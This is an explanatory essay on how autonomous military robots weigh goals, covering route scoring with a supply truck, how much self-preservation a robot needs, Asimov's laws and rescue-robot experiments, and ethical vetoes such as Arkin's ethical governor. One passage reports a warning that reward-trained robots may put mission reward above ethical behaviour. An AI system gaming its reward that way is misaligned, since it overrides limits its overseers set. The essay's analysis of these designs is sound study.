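Suppose the truck can now reach the platoon by a gully as well as by the road and the tree line. The figures in this example are invented. Each route's score is its travel time in minutes plus k times its exposed minutes, where k is the number of minutes of travel that one exposed minute is worth. The truck takes the route with the lowest score.

| Route | Travel minutes | Exposed minutes | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 1.875 | Score at k = 3 |
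|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 20 | 12 | 32 | 42.5 | 56 |
| Tree line | 35 | 4 | 39 | 42.5 | 47 |
| Gully | 29 | 9 | 38 | 45.9 | 56 |

The tree line beats the road when

35 + 4k < 20 + 12k

which gives 15 < 8k, or k > 1.875. In other words, the tree line takes 15 more minutes and saves eight exposed ones, so it is worth taking once each exposed minute counts for more than 15/8 minutes of travel.

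The gully ranks above the road only if 29 + 9k < 20 + 12k, which requires k > 3. It ranks above the tree line only if 29 + 9k < 35 + 4k, which requires k < 1.2. No value of k meets both conditions, so the gully never ranks first. Giving time and exposure separate weights does not change this, because only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. If the weight on time is zero, the tree line ranks first because it has the least exposure.

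Yet the gully is a reasonable choice. It is six minutes faster than the tree line and has three fewer minutes of exposure than the road. The gully is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither of the other routes improves on its time or exposure without being worse on the other measure.

### Why no weights select the gully

If the truck took the road on two trips in five and the tree line on the other three, its average travel time would be 29 minutes, the same as through the gully, and its average exposure would be 7.2 minutes, compared with the gully's 9. The gully's score is therefore at least as high as this average of the other two scores, whatever the weights. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers in it, so at least one of the other routes always does at least as well as the gully.

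The same argument applies to any weighted sum. If every route is plotted with time on one axis and exposure on the other, the efficient routes form a trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and minimizing the weighted sum slides that line toward the origin until it touches only one route. That route can be the road or the tree line, but no weights select the gully, because it lies in a dent in the curve between them. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the classic paper on this limitation.

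But the truck will make this trip only once, and an average over many trips doesn't help a platoon that needs water within half an hour. The commander may have good reason to choose the gully.

Such dents occur in ordinary route planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) had a planner trade path length against distance from two obstacles. With weighted sums, the planner mostly went around both obstacles and missed many efficient paths between them. Testing more weights would not have helped, because no weights select those paths.

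Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, measured the loss on a cluttered indoor map, using 2,000 random settings of the weights for length and closeness to obstacles. The weighted sum found 15 different efficient paths, while a method that can reach the dents found 69. The weighted sum scored 0.68 on coverage, an estimate of how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of paths matches or beats, and the other method scored 0.77. This difference was smaller probably because many of the missed paths were close to ones the weighted sum had found. The loss is more serious when, as with the truck, only a few routes exist and the weighted sum misses the one the commander needs.

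### Deadlines as constraints

The commander can send the truck through the gully with a different instruction, "arrive within 30 minutes, then minimize exposure." The deadline rules out the tree line, which takes 35 minutes, and the truck then chooses the gully because it has nine exposed minutes and the road has 12. Any deadline from 29 minutes up to just under 35 gives the same result. Textbooks call this the ε-constraint method, in which the planner optimizes one objective and sets an upper limit on each of the others. A deadline rules out routes just as a veto would rule out a fourth route through hospital grounds, except that the commander can change the deadline.

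ARGUS offers the commander three modes. "Balanced" minimizes a weighted sum of time and risk, "fast within risk" minimizes time while keeping every cell on the route under a risk ceiling, and "safe within time" minimizes risk while meeting a deadline. Soares and Grilo tried them on a model of a Portuguese army training area of about 30 square kilometers.

| Instruction | Distance | Travel time | Reported chance of survival |
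|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on time | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |
| All weight on risk | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |

The two deadlines produced compromises between time and concealment that a commander could ask for directly. Soares and Grilo tried the weighted sum only at its two extremes, so the results do not show whether a weight in between would have found the same routes. At a field exercise, they also loaded a route into the control software of a remotely operated vehicle. The software could read the route, but the exercise did not test whether the route would have hidden the vehicle from an enemy.

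Both deadline routes used all but one second of the time allowed. Under this instruction, arriving early has no value, so the planner will take ten minutes longer to avoid a tiny risk. A designer can prevent this by keeping the deadline and giving time a small weight in the objective.

The risk ceiling is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it applies to each cell, not to the accumulated risk of the whole route. With a ceiling of 0.5 per cell, ARGUS found a 24-minute route with a reported survival chance of 0.04 percent. Even if the risk is only 10 percent per cell, the chance of getting through 20 cells is 12 percent.

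Deadlines also make the search harder. When two unfinished routes meet at a crossroads, a planner that minimizes a weighted sum can discard the one with the higher sum. With a deadline, it may have to keep both a faster route and a safer one, because the safer one is usable only if the rest of the trip is short enough. The number of routes it must store can grow rapidly. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

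Soares and Grilo wrote a search algorithm that discards an unfinished route when even the fastest way onward would miss the deadline, or when even the safest way onward would make it no safer than a complete route already found. It also groups arrival times into narrow intervals and keeps only the safest route to each cell in each interval. It found the best route in 25 of 26 tests and came within 0.0025 percent of the lowest risk in the other. On the largest test, with more than 46,000 cells, it took about 1 to 22 seconds on a laptop, depending on the deadline. That is fast enough for a half-hour supply route, but too slow for the vehicle level of the NIST architecture, which plans 50 seconds ahead and replans about every five.

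A deadline also rules out routes that are only slightly late. If mud slows the gully route to 30 minutes and ten seconds, the truck must take the road and accept three more minutes of exposure to avoid being ten seconds late. If every route takes longer than 30 minutes, none is allowed, and the designer must have specified beforehand what the truck should do.

The weighted maximum can also reach the dents, by scoring a route by its worst weighted cost instead of the total. With k = 3, the road scores 36 for its exposure, the tree line 35 for its time, and the gully 29 for its time, so the gully is the best route. Wilde and colleagues show that suitable weights can select any Pareto-optimal route if the score includes a small extra term to break ties. Finding the route with the lowest score is also NP-hard on a map made of separate points and links. In the larger of the indoor maps that Kalavadia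 and colleagues tested with three objectives, an exact solver took 84.5 seconds on average, while their approximate solver took about 7 seconds with an average error of 2.7 percent. A time limit such as "within 30 minutes" is also easier for a commander to state and check than a weight inside a maximum.

A planner can also collect the efficient routes and let the commander choose. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a search that builds up the whole set in one run rather than restarting for each choice of weights. Soares and Grilo tried older methods of this kind on their large map and found them too slow for operational use.

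### Faults in the weights

Even when a weighted sum could choose the right route, errors in its terms, commonly mismatched units, can prevent it. Suppose one programmer records travel in minutes and another records exposure in seconds. With both weights set to 1, each exposed minute counts as 60 minutes of travel, and the truck would take an eight-hour detour to avoid eight minutes of exposure. An engineer can suspect this fault when one term decides every choice and moderate changes to the other weights have no effect. The remedy is to convert every term into one unit at a stated rate, as Oerlemans and colleagues do with β.

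Many designers instead rescale each cost to run from 0 to 1, but this can introduce a new error if the scale depends on the routes being compared. With the three routes above and equal weights, the road and the tree line tie. Adding a hopeless fourth route, which takes 80 minutes with 12 of them exposed, stretches the time scale from 15 minutes to 60. The tree line's extra 15 minutes then count for a quarter as much, so it wins easily, although neither route has changed. Fixing the scales before the mission prevents this.

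In the ARGUS results, the order of the routes from riskiest to safest is more trustworthy than the survival percentages, whose scale doesn't match the stated formula. Soares and Grilo report a total log-risk of 20.28 for the safest route, which under their formula means a survival chance of about two in a billion. They report 36 percent, which the formula gives only if the total is first divided by 20. They don't explain this division, but it also fits the other survival figures listed with log-risk totals. They also give two different survival chances, 12.06 and 4.7 percent, for the original 40-minute route.

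Double counting is harder to spot because each term looks sensible by itself. An engineer might add a penalty for exposed minutes and another for minutes on open ground. If the exposed minutes are the ones on open ground, the total counts them twice, and the tree line beats the road once k passes 0.94 instead of 1.875. The truck then no longer uses the rate the commander stated. Two terms that rise and fall together over many sample routes may be counting the same harm. The engineer should write down which harm each term represents and keep one term per harm.

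Weights tuned on one terrain can fail on another. Suppose a team sets k to 5 in farmland, where a detour to the nearest trees never adds more than a few minutes. The truck behaves well there, but in open country the same setting makes it drive 49 extra minutes to avoid ten exposed minutes. Oerlemans and colleagues set their parameters on a separate group of cases before the evaluation, which guards against tuning them to the test cases. Checking how much a result depends on the weight is also useful. *VCTP* (2026), on a planner for off-road driving, repeats a comparison of four methods with the weight on uncertain ground set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, but leaves its main results at the original setting. For the supply truck, such a check would show the choice changing at k = 1.875, which would matter to a commander who had set k to 1.8.

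Finally, a sum may not show how a harm is distributed. Twelve one-minute glimpses of the truck add as much to the sum as 12 minutes in continuous view, although the continuous view gives a gunner far more time to aim. If the routes with the lowest sums keep including long open stretches, a separate penalty or limit for the longest stretch would correct this.

### What weights do well

Weighted sums remain popular partly because they make planning fast. Once the planner has turned each segment into one number, it can use ordinary shortest-path search, which stays manageable on large maps. This matters most when a robot has to replan every few seconds.

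Weighted costs also prevent a small difference in one value from overriding a large difference in the other. At k = 3, the truck will accept a ten-second delay to avoid a minute of exposure, but not a ten-minute delay to avoid a second of it. A designer can combine weights with firm limits. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026) compares three planners for a ground vehicle near a target whose position is uncertain. One avoids the target's most likely position, and another avoids the whole region where the target probably is. The third also avoids that region and adds the remaining risk to the cost of the path. It chose a different detour, which reached the safer half of the map sooner. The supply truck could likewise have a 30-minute deadline and use weights to choose among the routes that meet it.

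Engineers can also learn weights from human choices, so a commander doesn't have to name a number. Wilde and colleagues point out that the simple form of the weighted sum makes learning from such feedback efficient. If an officer prefers the tree line to the road, her k must be above 1.875. If she then prefers the road to a 40-minute route with five exposed minutes, her k must also be below about 2.86.

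But if the officer prefers the gully to both original alternatives, no value of k fits her answers. Software that assumes a weighted sum would have to treat one of them as a mistake. An engineer who sees such a contradiction should first ask whether the officer has a deadline in mind.

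## Deciding how much danger the robot should accept for its mission

The commander wants to limit the time the truck is exposed because an enemy who sees it may destroy it. Weights and deadlines help the planner choose a route, but they don't determine whether the truck should go at all. When every route is dangerous, the value judgment module has to compare the value of the delivery with the value of the truck.

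### Why survival should be a derived value

A robot needs some self-preservation because a lost robot cannot complete any missions. Part of this follows from the mission goal itself. If the enemy destroys the truck on the way out, no water arrives, so a planner that maximizes the chance of delivery will avoid that danger without a separate penalty for damage. But the same planner will ignore every danger on the way home, because the water has already been delivered.

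The designer of an autonomous army supply truck has to give the truck's survival a value. That value should be derived from the benefits of keeping the truck, such as later deliveries and the money saved on a replacement. If the army plans to scrap the truck tomorrow, the value falls almost to zero, so the truck can carry one last load through heavy fire. With a large fixed penalty for damage, the truck might stay in its garage even when the platoon needed water.

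### The expected-value test

Let V be the value of completing the mission and p the chance of success. Let R be what the robot is worth to its owner and q the chance of losing it. If turning back is safe and earns nothing, pressing on is better when

pV > qR, or R < pV / q

With a mission value of 100, a 0.7 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of losing the robot, pressing on gains 70 on average and loses half of R, the robot's value, so it is the better choice unless R is more than 140. An R of 140 means that the commander would give up 1.4 such deliveries to keep the truck.

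The two chances add up to more than 1 because the truck can deliver the water and then be lost on the way home. With these figures, that happens on at least one trip in five.

Turning back may also be dangerous. If it carries a 0.2 chance of loss, pressing on adds only 0.3 to the risk, and the limit on R rises from 140 to about 233. Only the danger still ahead counts, so once the truck is most of the way through an exposed stretch, going back may be riskier than going on. In that case the truck should continue, however valuable it is. On the other hand, turning back may leave a second chance. If an attempt after dark would be worth 30, pressing on now gains only 40 more, and the limit falls from 140 to 80.

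The limit is sensitive to q, the estimated chance of loss. It is 175 when q is 0.4 and about 117 when q is 0.6, so an error of 0.1 in q can reverse the decision for a truck worth 130.

A designer can instead minimize regret, which Finkelstein's *Sun Tzu and Wisdom About Military Robotics* names as a conservative alternative to maximizing expected value. Regret is how much better the other choice would have turned out. One common version ignores probabilities and picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. If the truck turns back, the worst regret is 100, the value of a delivery it could have made safely. If it presses on, the worst regret is R, the value of a truck lost without delivering anything. A truck worth 120 would therefore turn back under this test, although it would press on under the expected-value test.

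### What the simple test omits

R should include the value of the missions lost while the robot is being replaced, as well as its purchase price. Suppose a replacement truck costs 60 and takes a week to arrive, and the lost truck would have made five more deliveries that week, each worth 20 after allowing for the delivery's risks. R is then 160, so the truck should turn back. If a spare is already in the yard, R is only 60.

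A robot is also worth more while it carries data it has not yet sent. Suppose the truck is worth 120, and its unsent film of a damaged bridge, which the commander needs to know about, adds 40. With a total value of 160, the truck should turn back, but once it has transmitted the film, its value drops to 120 and it can continue. The planner should therefore consider transmitting first, although a radio signal may reveal the truck's position.

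Capture can be worse for the owner than destruction because the enemy may get maps, radio codes or the cargo. The test can treat it as a separate outcome:

pV > qR + cK

where c is the chance of capture, already included in q, and K is the additional harm. For a truck worth 100, with c at 0.2 and K at 150, the right-hand side is 50 + 30 = 80. This exceeds 70, so the truck should turn back, although the simple test would have sent it on. Finkelstein writes that a robotic force can fight on without concern about capture. That is true of the machine, which has no prison to fear, but its owner may have a great deal to lose.

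Danger to bystanders is the most serious omission. If the truck burns behind the houses, the families there may die, and neither V nor R includes them. The engineer could subtract another term for this danger, but a valuable enough mission could outweigh it, just as it could outweigh the penalty for the closed road. People may also be in danger if the mission fails. If the soldiers will collapse without water, V includes their lives, and the test weighs those lives against a machine.

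### Survivable or expendable

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a study for the US Army, set a benchmark for vehicles that carry out a complex mission without further guidance. Such a vehicle should be about as able to survive and defend itself as a similar crewed vehicle on the same mission. The supply truck is more like the study's "Donkey", a load carrier in a less autonomous class.

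The benchmark covers what a vehicle can withstand, not what it should risk. The danger to the driver's life is the main reason for a crewed truck to turn back. Losing an unmanned truck with the same armor on the same road does much less harm, so under the expected-value test it should often continue where a crewed truck should stop.

Finkelstein, head of Robotic Technology Inc., argues that robots can be either more survivable than crewed vehicles or expendable. An army could use expendable robots as bait. They could also risk destruction by using nonlethal weapons or trying to capture enemy soldiers instead of killing them, which would spare people on both sides. Finkelstein expects robots to be much cheaper than crewed systems. Where robots are scarce or expensive, R is high and the case for treating them as expendable is weaker.

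Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own existence. Human soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defense, but a robot need not. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee armies will build robots this way. Their position still lets a robot defend fellow soldiers, and it allows some unintended civilian deaths that the law of war would excuse.

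The argument applies to an unarmed truck too. If a hostile crowd surrounds a crewed truck, the driver may force a way through and injure people to save himself, whereas a robotic truck can stop and let the crowd wreck it. An enemy who learns this can halt any delivery by sending a few people into the road. This is a disadvantage for the platoon, but the commander can reduce it by sending an escort or a second truck.

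Some robots have both a self-defense goal and a duty toward the person attacking them. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple demonstration by Selmer Bringsjord's group. A small humanoid robot guards a prisoner of war who attacks it, and it can either hit back or hold still. Bringsjord's group argues that the robot's underlying software must be able to detect this conflict, and should then either prevent the two clashing modules from being installed together or override the self-defense goal.

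### Asimov's laws and the robot that circled

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are an early ranked list of values for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others.

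Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) shows how such a list can fail. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which their station needs for protection from the sun. One of them gives the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it is weak. The manufacturer has also strengthened Speedy's drive to protect itself, because the model was expensive. As Speedy approaches a danger near the selenium pool, its drive to retreat grows until it equals its drive to obey. Speedy then circles the pool at that distance instead of fetching the selenium.

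A simple invented model shows why adjusting the strengths doesn't help. Let the order pull the robot toward the pool with a constant strength a, and let the danger push it away with strength b/d at distance d. The two balance at

d = b / a

With a = 2 and b = 100, the robot circles at 50 meters. Doubling the strength of the order reduces that distance to 25 meters, while doubling the danger instead increases it to 100 meters. In the story, the men increase the danger to drive Speedy home, but the robot only settles at a new distance. One of the men then walks out into heat that could kill him, and the First Law overrides the other two.

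As worded, Asimov's laws give even a casual order strict priority over self-protection, so no gain in the robot's safety could make up for disobedience. Speedy, the robot in his story "Runaround", instead behaves as if the laws were terms in a weighted sum.

The expected-value test can produce the same behavior if the truck repeats it every few seconds. Suppose the truck is worth exactly 140. Near the front, it estimates the chance of loss at 0.51 and turns around. A few hundred meters back, the estimate falls to 0.49 and the truck turns toward the front again. It could use up its fuel and the daylight this way, where the enemy can see it.

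### A robot that interrupts its task to rescue others

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that would leave its own route to keep other robots, which stood in for humans, out of a hole. The hole was a 60-centimeter square that existed only in software. The stand-ins could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and they drove straight toward it.

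The rescuing robot used a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicted how each available action would affect it and the others. Every half second, the simulator tested about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead. In the researchers' simpler example of the scoring, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
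|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here, it moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision. This rule puts the human first without weighting the two dangers. A weighted sum would lead to the same action only if the robot's danger counted for less than 1.5 times the human's. Above that, standing still would have the lower total.

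On the physical robots, Winfield and colleagues approximated the rule with a sum. One term drew the robot toward its goal. A stronger term drew it toward another robot, but only when the simulator predicted danger to that robot.

When the rescuer was alone, it steered around the hole and reached its goal every time. When one other robot was heading for the hole, the rescuer succeeded in every run by leaving its course, coming close enough to trigger the other robot's collision avoidance, and then resuming its trip.

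The researchers then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had enough time to save one robot, but it started toward one, turned toward the other when the next prediction favored that one, and reached neither in time. Its controller kept no record of its previous choice. The successes depended partly on small accidental differences in starting time and position, which made one robot appear to be in danger first.

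Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing which of the two victims to save, because they thought ethicists should decide that. This is a good reason not to let an engineer rank the victims, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that makes the robot stick with its choice. Such a rule need not favor either victim, and it could probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failures.

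### Committing to a choice

The simplest remedy is to choose at random between equal options and keep to the choice. A reader who commented on Winfield's post quoted this solution from a later Asimov novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, in which modern robots use it when facing two equal harms.

A robot that commits completely to one plan might continue toward someone who no longer needs help. A designer can instead require a new plan to outscore the current one by a set margin. Suppose the robot is heading for one of two people, and rescuing that person scores 0.80 while rescuing the other scores 0.78. Half a second later, the scores are 0.78 and 0.81. Without a margin the robot would turn around, but with a margin of 0.2 it continues. If the first person stops walking and the score for rescuing them drops to 0.3, the robot switches.

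In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied a margin of 0.2 between the best option and the next best. This kept noise in the scores from causing needless switches in their tests, which involved only one person in danger. With two people in equal danger, one rescue might never outscore the other by 0.2, and the robot could carry on with its errand. Measuring the margin between each option and the current plan, after a random first choice, avoids this problem.

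They also had the robot discard any interception point it could not reach before the person did. With two people in danger, this check would stop the robot from turning toward someone it could no longer help.

The commander could set two limits for the supply truck. The truck might set out only if the estimated chance of loss is below 0.45 and turn back only if that chance rises above 0.55. Between the two limits, it would continue what it was doing. It should also reconsider when something important changes, such as when a message reports that the platoon has moved.

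### Later experiments with ranked values

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the rescue rule as a program that first selects the actions least dangerous to humans and then, among those, the ones least dangerous to the robot. They placed a robot, two simulated humans and a hole on a five-by-five grid and used software to examine every possible run. One human never fell, but the other fell in about 72 percent of cases. The robot's first move, made before it could tell that anyone was in danger, took it to a far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second human. The ranking was correct, but the program evaluated only one action ahead, so it could not select a position from which the robot could still help both humans.

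Dennis and colleagues point out another weakness in their program, which cannot let the robot's destruction outweigh a minor harm to a human. If the robot could avoid destruction only by moving a little too close to someone, it would accept destruction. That would be a poor choice if the robot were an expensive truck, and the person nearby might well agree.

Vanderelst and Winfield tested all three of Asimov's laws with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. They labeled one of the arena's two destinations dangerous. Without an order from the "human", the robot abandoned its assigned trip to the dangerous destination and went to the safe one. When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous destination, it obeyed. When the "human" walked toward the danger, the robot stepped in the way, even though this put it closer to the danger than the "human" was. In the last test,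 the robot delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the "human".

The software produced this order partly by adding scores. It scored the robot's safety from 0 to 1 and set the penalty for disobedience higher than the greatest possible gain in safety. Adding scores can work like a ranking as long as every score has a fixed range. The rescues also depended on speed, because the robot could walk at about eight centimeters per second and the "human" at about three, so the robot could usually get there first. A robot no faster than the person would have fewer chances to help.

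Bremner and colleagues repeated the four tests with a stricter method. Their software compares two plans first by the human's distance from danger, then by how well they carry out an order, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. It moves to the next comparison only if the plans tie on the current one. The results matched the earlier ones, though the researchers report only one representative trial of each test.

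They also used thresholds to decide when plans tie. If both plans keep the person at least 1.5 meters from the danger, the software treats the plans as equally safe for that person, even if one leaves a much larger gap. This partly fixes the weakness in the 2015 program, because the robot no longer has to sacrifice itself to make an already safe person slightly safer. Raising the threshold for the robot's own distance from the danger makes it more protective of itself, because more differences in its own danger then count.

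In a fifth test, Bremner and colleagues reduced the threshold to one meter and added a lower-ranked rule that favored arriving early at the interception point. Both of the points the robot was considering met the new threshold, so it chose the one where it would wait longer for the person. The robot stopped the person much closer to the danger than before, but it stood directly in their path instead of arriving from the side, so the rescue depended less on predicting walking speed exactly.

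However, a threshold, like a deadline, can let a tiny difference decide between plans. With a limit of 1.5 meters, a plan that leaves the person at 1.51 meters beats one that leaves the person at 1.49, even if only the first destroys the robot. Sensor noise could easily exceed those two centimeters. The designer of the supply truck should set each threshold where crossing it makes a real difference to someone's safety, and should ignore differences too small for the sensors to measure.

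## Enforcing legal and ethical limits as vetoes

Suppose the supply truck has a fourth way to reach the platoon, through the grounds of a hospital. This route takes 18 minutes, and the compound's walls would hide the truck for all but three of them. It is faster than the road and better hidden than the tree line. But the truck would be sheltering behind patients, and the law of armed conflict forbids armies to use hospitals as shields. Each route's score is still travel minutes plus k times exposed minutes, and to keep the truck out of the hospital grounds, an engineer adds a penalty of 20 to this route's score.

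| Route | Score | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 20 + 12k | 32 | 50 | 56 | 68 |
| Tree line | 35 + 4k | 39 | 45 | 47 | 51 |
| Gully | 29 + 9k | 38 | 51.5 | 56 | 65 |
| Hospital | 18 + 20 + 3k | 41 | 45.5 | 47 | 50 |

The penalty works while k is low. The hospital route beats the tree line when

38 + 3k < 35 + 4k

which means k > 3. An officer who hears an enemy drone and raises k to 4 wants only better concealment, but the change sends the truck through the hospital.

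With a penalty of 100, the truck stays out of the compound until k passes 83. This assumes the tree line is open. If mines close it, the gully becomes the best alternative at high values of k, and the truck enters the compound once k passes about 15. To choose a safe penalty, the engineer would have to know every weight a commander might set and every route that might close.

A veto removes the hospital route from the comparison, so the robot can't choose it at any value of k. The engineer can apply the veto by deleting the compound's cells from the map before the search begins, as with cells under deep water.

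Robots that learn from numerical rewards have a similar weakness. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) warn in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that such a robot may put the reward for a mission goal above the reward for ethical behavior. They add that other researchers have made progress by placing constraints on such planners.

Deleting cells works for a hospital because a hospital does not move. But whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is near the target at that moment, so software has to check the attack's lawfulness just before the robot acts.

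### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a check for armed robots. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He published the overall design in 2007, and *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of its central part. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds.

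The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It examines only lethal actions. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission details into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). It then collects the constraints in force. Each one has a condition that the software can test and a description that a person can read. For example, the prohibition that protects monuments and religious buildings has this condition:

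target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

The governor tests the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of their conditions is true. Otherwise, it looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack unless at least one applies. If F stands for a prohibition and O for an obligation, the rule is

attack allowed = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

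Legal permission alone therefore does not allow the robot to fire. In their report on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues defend this stricter test partly because it helps establish who authorized the killing.

Prohibitions from the laws of war remain in memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Each mission's rules of engagement go into a separate, short-term store.

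An attack that passes both tests reaches a final stage, which chooses the weapon and the point of release. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards release points that would violate a prohibition and picks the remaining one with the least expected harm. It then checks whether that harm is justified by the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

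Arkin and his coauthors base this stage on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to actively try to reduce civilian harm as well as not intend it. The algorithm falls somewhat short of that because it stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it can choose a bomb that endangers several civilians when a missile would have endangered none. It also weighs civilian harm against military value, so only the prohibitions work as vetoes.

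### What the governor's simulations tested

The prototype controlled a simulated aircraft carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. The researchers set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, leaving the governor to stop any unlawful attack. They describe two scenarios in detail.

In the first, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint caused the refusal.

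In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. An obligation to engage convoys applies, and the target is important enough to permit low collateral damage. The software rejects a release point that would damage the hospital. It eventually finds one that leaves both buildings undamaged, although the people in the taxi may die.

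In both scenarios, the governor received correct facts. The aircraft had already identified the soldiers, and its map already showed the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification in the confusion of war a major assumption of their research. The weapon data and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. The researchers report no attempts to deceive the aircraft and no comparison of the governor's decisions with those of soldiers or military lawyers. The scenarios show that the logic can produce the intended answers in two cases, but not that an armed robot would obey the law.

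In the sample data, the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can injure or kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A strike 600 feet from a hospital would therefore pass a check for structural damage while still endangering the patients. Their safety would depend on whether the software counted them among the expected casualties. A larger test should examine this gap.

### Mission orders for underwater vehicles

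Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School put the limits into the mission orders instead. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, modeled their control software on a submarine crew. The lowest level moves the rudders, as junior sailors would. The middle level, like the officers on watch, handles jobs such as following a course or avoiding obstacles. The top level, like the captain, only selects which task comes next.

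The example mission has five tasks: search area A, take a sample there, search area B, meet another vehicle, and return to base. The orders specify what the vehicle does if each task succeeds or fails. For instance, if the search of area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample and goes to area B. Because the mission never loops back to an earlier task, it has a limited number of possible sequences of success and failure, in this case 18. A person can test them all by playing the part of the vehicle and answering "yes" or "no" when the program prompts for each task's outcome.

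The school's researchers then attach permissions, restrictions and required human decisions to the tasks. Invented orders for the supply truck could look like this:

| Task | Permission needed to start | Restriction throughout | Human decision | If a restriction is about to be broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the depot | commander releases the truck | brakes and cameras work | none | stop and call the depot |
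| Drive to the platoon | map is up to date | stay out of the hospital and the closed stretch of road | whether to use the track behind the houses | pull in at the last safe stopping place and ask |
| Unload the water | platoon identifies itself | nobody near the tailgate while it moves | none | stop the tailgate |
| Return to the depot | platoon confirms delivery or cancels it | same as on the way out | same as on the way out | same as on the way out |

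In the 2013 version, breaking an ethical constraint counted as failing the task. The 2022 version gives each task a separate exit for constraint breaches, because the vehicle often needs to respond differently to a breach than to an ordinary failure. For example, the truck might search further up the valley if it can't find the platoon, but it should turn away if it is about to enter the hospital compound.

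With a third exit for each task, a five-task mission has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which a tester could still check one by one. A 20-task mission could have more than three billion, so exhaustive testing requires short orders or orders with few branches.

The researchers also wrote a formal description of missions that software can check before departure. It records which tasks a vehicle can perform and which constraints it can recognize. If a mission requires the vehicle to stay 1,000 meters from other ships and nobody has recorded that it can detect ships, the check rejects the mission. This is useful for catching restrictions the vehicle cannot obey. But the check relies on the designers' claims about the vehicle and does not establish, for example, how well its sonar works in rough water.

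The school had already tested its mission software in the ocean on two robot submarines, Phoenix and Aries, but without the ethical constraints. Brutzman and colleagues tested the constraints with a person typing the answers, and exhaustive testing covered the order of the tasks but not everything the vehicle might encounter during a task. They also point out that there are few civilians underwater and that charts show most structures on the seabed. The supply truck would encounter many more people and have many more chances to misjudge a restriction.

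Brutzman and colleagues present their method as an alternative to robots with moral reasoning and artificial guilt, which they call an unrealized engineering goal. That criticism applies more to other parts of Arkin's research than to the governor, whose prototype uses simple logic. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the reasoning does not have to be deep because the rules are often so explicit. He also said his group was using a version of the governor for health care.

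### Perception, precise rules and a safe default

The truck can avoid the hospital only if its map or cameras identify the hospital. Similarly, the governor's rule for cultural landmarks applies only if the software produces a statement that the target is near one. If nobody has mapped a cemetery and the sensors don't recognize it, the prohibition does not apply. An engineer can reverse this default by allowing an attack only where a recent survey has found no protected sites. Missing information would then block attacks, including some lawful ones.

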